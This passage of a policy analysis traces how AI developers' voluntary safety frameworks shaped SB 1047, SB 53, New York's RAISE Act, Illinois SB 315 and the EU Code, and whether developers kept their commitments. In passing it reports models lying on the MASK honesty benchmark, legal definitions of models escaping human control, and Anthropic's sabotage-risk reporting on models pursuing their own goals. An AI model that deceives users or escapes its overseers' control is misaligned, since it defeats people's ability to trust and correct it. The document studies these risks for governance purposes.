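Wiener used the companies' promises far more directly than his opponents did. On the day of OpenAI's letter, he replied that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they’ve already committed to doing", which was to test large models for catastrophic risks (TechYes, *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). His office also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

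A company that has publicly promised to test its models has trouble explaining why a law requiring those tests would be harmful. OpenAI avoided this difficulty by objecting to who would regulate it, and said little about what the regulator would require.

Other supporters argued, much as Wiener did, that the bill was "merely formalizing voluntary commitments" that most developers had already made to the White House and at Seoul, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) report in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, TheZvi, a blogger who backed the bill, summed up most of its safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it".

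SIIA was right that the bill went beyond voluntary commitments, so "merely" was an exaggeration. No company had promised to pay damages or let the attorney general sue it. The gap was even larger in May, when the bill still included the perjury provision. By presenting the bill as codification, supporters drew attention to its least controversial part, while most of the opposition was to the other parts.

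The companies' positions on the bill provide a small test of the stepping-stone claim that adopting a framework makes a developer more willing to accept a law. Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Of the three large developers with frameworks (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), two opposed the bill. Musk supported it, though his company xAI had not yet published a framework. Five cases can't establish much, but having a framework clearly didn't guarantee support for a law that resembled it.

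### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) objected most to the bill covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous, and that a law that overlooked them could give the public "a false sense of security". Christiano had feared that the name "responsible scaling" would have the same effect, but Newsom was talking about the bill, not the companies' commitments.

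He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

Newsom also objected that the bill lacked an adequate basis in evidence. He wanted rules that were informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and could keep pace with the technology. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and to his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

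Newsom also raised competitiveness in his veto message. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and later warned that the bill might curtail innovation that served the public good.

Newsom did not cite voluntary commitments among his reasons for the veto. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", which is hard to reconcile with a preference for relying on company promises. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

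The closest thing to a voluntary arrangement in Newsom's veto message is the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had told him in August that the institute would probably issue non-binding guidance based on its collaboration with AI companies. But Newsom cited the institute's work as a source of evidence for regulation, alongside studies by state agencies that did not depend on any company's promise.

Newsom's veto message does not mention the voluntary commitments, although CalChamber had put the argument about them to him directly in a letter three weeks earlier. The message does include two other points from that letter, criticism of the size threshold and the number of leading AI companies in California. Newsom might still have found the companies' promises reassuring without wanting to say so publicly.

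### Wiener's reply

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the large companies' commitments "admirable" but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He added that companies trying to build an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

In August he had used the same commitments to show that the bill required little. The two positions are consistent, because a promise can be sensible and still need enforcement. But it is awkward for a legislator to argue that a bill codifies what companies have already promised. Praising those promises makes the law seem less urgent, and it becomes harder to present the law as a small step if he stresses that promises fail.

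Wiener still saw some use for industry agreements. In September 2026, he and two other state legislators called on AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They wanted the agreement to be independently verified, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

### Which explanations fit the veto

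Several explanations for the bill's defeat have nothing to do with voluntary commitments. Of these, Newsom set out his objection to the size threshold most fully, and SIIA's coalition had raised the same objection in May. It may not have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also places its main duties on large frontier developers. He may have accepted that bill because it required less of them.

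Concern about competitiveness explains the bill's defeat better than the voluntary commitments do. Nearly every opponent raised it in some form, Newsom featured it prominently, and it is a much stronger argument against a bill with audits and penalties than against one mainly about disclosure. A company can make this argument whether or not it has a safety framework.

OpenAI and CalChamber argued that Washington, not the states, should regulate frontier AI, and both cited the voluntary White House commitments as evidence that Washington was already acting. Newsom rejected this argument, at least in public. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

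The federal alternative was also slow to arrive. Within days of the veto, Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported new calls for federal legislation. One was addressed to members of Congress who had urged Newsom to reject the bill, citing federal work as an alternative.

The dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use and modify, is harder to assess. Opponents feared that the bill would make developers responsible for what strangers did with their models. Mozilla wrote to Wiener, the Assembly and Newsom's office about this, together with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which develop or host open models. Lofgren warned that developers would stop releasing open models. Legislators dealt with part of the problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, but the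 concerns about liability remained.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he didn't mention open models, even though concerns about them were among the most common objections to it. An argument can evidently matter in a campaign without appearing in the veto message, so his silence about voluntary commitments doesn't prove that they had no effect. But the dispute over open models gave particular companies and researchers a reason to fight the bill, while no opponent seems to have joined the campaign because of voluntary commitments. Those who cited the commitments had several other objections and would almost certainly have opposed the bill anyway.

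Without the commitments, OpenAI could still have cited the executive order, the federal institute and the bills in Congress. CalChamber would have had to drop one sentence about its members' good faith and describe its alternative differently. Wiener would have lost much more, because he could not have said that companies had already agreed to the tests in his bill. Anthropic could not have used its own experience to show that the burden was reasonable, but it would also have had less evidence for its case against prescriptive rules.

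Judging by the public record, the commitments probably helped SB 1047 more than they hurt it. The evidence that if-then commitments caused the veto is very weak. Better evidence suggests that they helped make the bill less strict before it reached Newsom, who vetoed it anyway. Evidence of private lobbying could change this assessment, particularly if companies told the governor's office that their frameworks made the bill unnecessary.

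On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of researchers to advise on what should replace it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, saying that it put the group's "trust but verify" approach into practice through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

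## How far were the frameworks written into law in the EU and US states?

By July 2026 the European Union and three American states had adopted rules that require the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The rules differ on the "then" part of an if-then commitment. Under the European rules, a developer must not proceed with a model until it has judged the risks acceptable. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to keep whatever promises it made in its own framework.

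### The European Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article gives little detail on how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts and published in July 2025, supplies that detail in a chapter of ten commitments on safety and security. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

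Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has the duties in Article 55 of the Act. It may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even for companies that sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Article 101 also lets it fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

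A company that signs must identify a model's systemic risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. It decides mainly by using tiers based on the model's capabilities, plus a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail. Its framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will reach the next tier. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with them before going further. It might keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

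This is an if-then commitment backed by a regulator. The safety margin serves the same purpose as Karnofsky's buffer. The rule against proceeding applies to development as well as release, whereas SB 1047 had no such rule for development.

The Code also addresses part of Campos's criticism of RSPs, because signatories must decide how much risk is acceptable and measure themselves against that limit. But the developer still chooses the limit and may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which is no more precise than the "unlikely" that Campos objected to.

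Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model that explains why they think its risks are acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore check test results that lawmakers could not see in 2024, at least for companies that signed.

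### What the American states require

California's SB 53 defines the harm but leaves developers to define the warning signs. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived text of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so on this point the law covers more than the company's promise did.

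A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The ten topics do not include the conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment. The developer must explain how it reviews its test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it can comply without naming any result that would make it stop.

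Suppose tests suggest that a new model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, as in Karnofsky's example. In the EU, a signatory would have to add safeguards or hold the model back until it could justify the remaining risk to the AI Office. In California, the developer would have to follow its own framework. Releasing the model would break the law if the developer had promised not to release such a model, but a developer that had promised only to consider suitable safeguards could consider them, release the model and publish a summary of its findings.

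SB 53 creates some duties that a voluntary promise cannot. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Developers will fund the office, which can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

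The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which imposes the same framework duty and adds an annual independent audit. The Californian and New York laws don't require such an audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act.

| | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
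|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sign and provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with the main duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| Framework | The company must adopt and follow one, give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary | Large developers must publish and follow one | As in California | As in California |
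| Danger thresholds | The developer sets them, but they must be measurable and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached | The developer sets them | The developer sets them | The developer sets them |
| Safeguards or a halt | The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
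| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No required audit | No required audit | Independent audit every year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
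| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than California's. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Where the drafters got their ideas

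The company frameworks probably explain much of what is in the EU's code of practice, but not why the EU has one, since the AI Act already provided for codes of practice. The drafters used the frameworks' basic design of capability tiers matched to safeguards. They also defined "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that finds a better test can therefore raise what regulators expect of its rivals, but if all the developers settled for less, the standard would fall. SB 1047's test of reasonable care had the same weakness.

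California's law drew most directly on the work of a group of experts. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In June the researchers whom Newsom had appointed after his veto published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July Wiener amended his bill to require published safety protocols. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found key elements of the report in the final law, and the legislature cited the report in its findings.

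The same Californian findings mention the developers' voluntary frameworks, which is the most direct evidence that the commitments influenced a statute. New York's legislators repeated the passage in nearly the same words, but this adds little evidence because they were plainly working from the Californian text. The Illinois act has no findings. The evidence that legislators acted because of the frameworks therefore comes largely from California.

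An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and no developer as the source of SB 53, which bears on the charge that the industry wrote its own rules. The companies had a less direct influence, since by 2025 anyone drafting such a bill would have found a dozen or so companies' documents to start from and few alternatives.

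The law now influences the frameworks as well. In August 2025 METR, which had proposed RSPs as a testbed for regulation two years earlier, released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers. The draft drew primarily on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company frameworks. In a November version, METR (2025) marked which passages came from the Code and which from SB 53. The think tank CSET thought the Code might similarly shape expectations of developers worldwide.

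### Which developers supported the laws

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

The strength of the companies' frameworks does not explain that split. METR found all the parts of a full if-then commitment in six frameworks, including Meta's but not xAI's. Signing is also weaker evidence of support for regulation than it looks, because the Act's duties applied to these companies anyway and the Code gave them an agreed way of meeting those duties.

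Anthropic was the most prominent developer to endorse SB 53. OpenAI instead wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly contained a provision similar to the one OpenAI wanted. It would have let developers with a suitable safety protocol meet one of the bill's main duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. With such a provision, a legislature would allow a company's voluntary agreement to replace the state's own rules.

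After New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it and called for a federal law. In Illinois, the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reported that the bill's audit provision was still contentious among some industry groups when the legislature passed it.

This roughly fits the argument about compliance costs. Companies accepted duties to publish frameworks they had already written, and objections grew when a bill added new requirements.

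### New York's stricter version

New York is a better example than SB 1047 for critics who say that the commitments led to weaker laws. Both houses of the legislature passed a stronger version of the state's law, and the governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would then rewrite it.

In its original form, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) said a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, or seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

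New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Lawmakers reportedly had to agree to changes that Governor Hochul wanted, and she and the legislative leaders used California's new law as the framework for the final act, according to JD Supra. The amended act does not ban deploying dangerous models. Its maximum penalties are a tenth of the original, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that enforcement won't begin until January 2027.

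The amendment also changed which companies have the main duties. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final act uses revenue instead. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but earned $50 million a year would have had the main duties under the original act but does not have them under the final one. It would still have to publish basic information about its models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

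Some of the changes made the law stronger. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the amended definition includes models that escape human control. They also created an office that can make rules. But they removed the original act's ban on releasing a model that was too dangerous.

New York's case is the best evidence from any of these laws for one form of the substitute claim, that voluntary commitments led to weaker law. California's legislators wrote company practice into SB 53, which then gave New York's governor a milder model that the industry could accept. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and in New York, following it meant weakening a stricter law to match.

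The evidence is limited because New York's original act also relied on a protocol that the developer wrote, so the frameworks probably helped to shape both the strict version and the mild one. Hochul might also have insisted on cuts whatever California had done. Without SB 53 to copy, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047, leaving New York with no law.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

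SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but doesn't specify which document that has to be. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have submitted its RSP.

Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner than the RSP, saying it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary RSP, while the legally binding document was vague. She concludes that if the most safety-conscious developer responds to the law by promising as little as possible, the others will follow.

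When Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the new document would be used to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It said the RSP would remain a voluntary policy describing what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from or went beyond the law.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping voluntary commitments separate from legally enforceable frameworks, in line with METR's case for testing procedures in company policies first. Companies would promise less if every ambitious promise became enforceable on the day they published it. But the separation also meant that SB 53 did not cover the promise people cared about most, Anthropic's commitment to pause. Anthropic had kept that commitment in a document outside the law's scope, and dropped it in February 2026.

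Submitting the RSP would not have preserved that commitment, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons for the change anyway. The weakness is therefore more in the law, which lets any developer lower its own legal standard by explaining why, than in Anthropic's choice of document.

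SB 53 may still cover some statements in the RSP, because it bans a developer from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that claimed in a voluntary policy to have safeguards it didn't have could probably face a penalty for the claim, though not for lacking the safeguards.

Gallagher also argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She is probably right, in which case something other than the fine made Anthropic cautious. A court finding that it had broken a safety law would hurt the company much more by damaging its reputation. And if the same document also serves as evidence of compliance in Europe, a loose promise in it could matter to a regulator that can impose much larger fines.

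Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of prescription, but his argument depends on developers using that freedom well. Anthropic's compliance framework is evidence against him, though only one case, because Anthropic had publicly supported the law and still used the freedom to write a thinner document. Ball could fairly answer that thresholds fixed by statute in 2025 might have become outdated, given how ambiguous Anthropic found its own thresholds.

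SB 53 therefore set a low minimum for companies. Several of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had never published a framework, and a large developer can no longer operate in California without publishing one. Companies can still promise more than the law requires, but the law gives them a reason to put their more ambitious promises in some other document, where breaking them is not an offence.

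Gallagher identifies three gaps in the laws: weak minimum standards for what a framework must contain, no independent check that the company followed it, and nothing to stop the company from weakening it. All three describe California well. They fit the EU less well, because signatories there must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", and the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks applies however a company rewrites its framework. Illinois has tried to address the lack of an independent check.

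### From published frameworks to audits

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

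The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. This seems to fit the stepping-stone claim. Companies published frameworks voluntarily, California made publication compulsory with SB 53, and less than a year after Newsom signed that law, Illinois required someone to check the frameworks. Hubinger had predicted that a weak first law would not be the last chance to legislate, and the Illinois law did build on an earlier one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states.

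SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. So would SB 53 as it stood in August 2025, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the requirement had been removed by the time Newsom signed the bill. Illinois therefore revived an idea that California had twice failed to enact. Legislators didn't need several years of experience with company frameworks to think of audits, and SB 53 had been in force for only about six months when Illinois acted. California's mild law may well have made Illinois's stricter one easier to pass, because everything except the audit was already familiar. There is little sign that anyone had learned from the frameworks that audits were now practical.

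When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke in a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats of putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. Both gave reasons for having a law, but neither claimed that voluntary practice had shown what it should contain.

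Illinois also reversed the order in Karnofsky's timeline by making audits compulsory first and giving the profession until 2028 to build the capacity to do them. Gallagher mentions one organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, that is starting to build this capacity. If there are enough competent auditors by then, it will be partly because the law created demand for them.

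The audits are also narrow in scope. Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and they must assess its internal controls. The act does not require them to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible or its safeguards adequate. If a framework commits a developer only to considering further safeguards at a certain tier, the auditor can confirm only that the developer considered them. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because she thinks the company designed that document to be easy to comply with.

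To make the audits more demanding, someone other than the developers would have to write the standard. Gallagher points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, under which governments would set the outcomes and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. No American state has tried this. New York's new office may come closest, depending on how far its rulemaking power extends. If it can require particular safeguards at particular levels of capability, it could enforce if-then commitments that developers did not write.

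## Did developers keep their commitments, and what followed when they did not?

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks adds little unless they have been breaking them. Nobody has directly measured how often companies comply. The closest evidence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covers the eight promises that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. These promises were broader and vaguer than if-then commitments, but they were presented as a stopgap, which the companies said they intended to keep until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

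### What outsiders could measure

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, but half of them had nothing to label because they made no models that generate either. The other eight averaged 84 percent.

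Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks on all three indicators, so the average can't be higher than about 21 percent. The low scores are worrying because secure storage was half of the "then" part in Karnofsky's example. Companies also have the best reason to keep quiet about their practices in this area.

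The scores can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better than the second group's did. If so, companies were partly promising to do what they already did, and such promises are easy to keep and to turn into law.

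The most detailed evidence on the safety frameworks themselves covers what companies promised, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. Co-author Siméon Campos had criticized RSPs in 2023 for ignoring ordinary risk management, and the criteria adapt a scheme he helped write, so the low scores are not surprising. The score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on each point is more telling. It would get 54 percent, so companies could have promised three times as much as the median without going beyond what some competitor had already put in writing.

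While Stelling and colleagues were doing their study, xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks and weakened parts of them without clearly explaining why. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as its example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research, but replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by arguing that competitors' models already posed similar risks.

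A company can weaken its published framework without weakening its practice, and outsiders mostly can't tell whether the practice has changed. Gallagher notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and external assessments of compliance still limited.

### Three disputed launches

Gallagher describes three launches in which a developer appears to have broken its own framework. The companies' answers also come from her article.

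In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

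OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that kind of autonomy, so even on its own reading, the safeguards depended on a threshold that it could not reliably detect.

Google's case depends on whether it had released a new model. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told Gallagher's organisation that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep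 Think had already been running on the newer model.

That is an inference, because a mode that spends more computation on each problem can score higher with the same underlying model. But the commitment was about performance, and a jump from 31 to 85 percent looks material whichever model produced it. If Google ran further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate but not published the results.

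xAI had set itself a number. Under its August 2025 framework, it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that this was a coding model, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on a user's behalf. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it is below the limit only if it measures lying.)

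Of the three, xAI's looks the most clearly like a breach, because a commitment with a number in it leaves less room for dispute. Outsiders can more easily check a precise commitment and catch a company breaking it, which gives companies an incentive to make vague ones.

SB 53 had been in force for only a few weeks when OpenAI and Google made these releases. Without such a law, a company decides what its own ambiguous wording means. Under SB 53, a Californian court could in principle decide what the wording required, if the disputed documents were the ones the companies had published to comply with the law. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

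### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Unlike in these cases, Anthropic changed its policy openly and explained why. Before February 2026, it called its RSP a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. It said it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

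Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, and GovAI traces how it grew between versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. This provision was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

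Anthropic had also reported some smaller failures. In its review of the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to establish the safety buffer the policy required. It judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and relaxed the rule on buffers.

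Anthropic loosened other requirements in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the one below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave reasons for both changes, saying of the second that few employees would be capable of stealing a model and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. But TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added to the company's list of shortcomings that requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient", and the timing of the changes makes that criticism hard to dismiss.

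Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and went much further.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception for competitors applies | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
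| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever competitors do |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

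Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the new AI research threshold, in two situations. The first is when it clearly has a significant lead over everyone else. The second is when all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it can't yet match them. A delay harms a company least in these situations. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it could before it had any policy.

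The change to the AI research threshold is the hardest to defend on timing. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the obligation. In its favour, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

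### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's official reason was a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so if one pauses and the rest don't, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic said this had "not yet arisen" but looked likely. It also said that some safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

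Anthropic said it dropped its most demanding commitments partly because its test results were ambiguous and partly because of the "anti-regulatory political climate." By this account, those commitments depended on a law that would bind its competitors, and no such law came in time. The stepping-stone claim assumes the opposite order, in which voluntary commitments lead to binding law.

Anthropic's review of its RSP gave a mixed account of whether the policy had prompted governments to act. Anthropic said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. It claimed that their principles had helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code, and called such transparency rules "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". But it also said that government action on safety had been slow, and that it no longer expected such action to come "organically"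 as AI crossed dangerous thresholds. A company reviewing its own policy is likely to overstate its influence, so the admission that dangerous capabilities had not prompted governments to act is stronger evidence than the claim about the state laws.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been apparent for some time. He had been pushing for the change for about a year.

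The flaw Karnofsky described in most detail was the effect on Anthropic's own judgment. The next safety levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that they would build models that needed it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought that declaring a model had reached one of those levels could have been "extremely damaging to the company" and would have brought the public little benefit. He therefore felt pressure to conclude that models had not reached those levels, or that the safeguards were on track.

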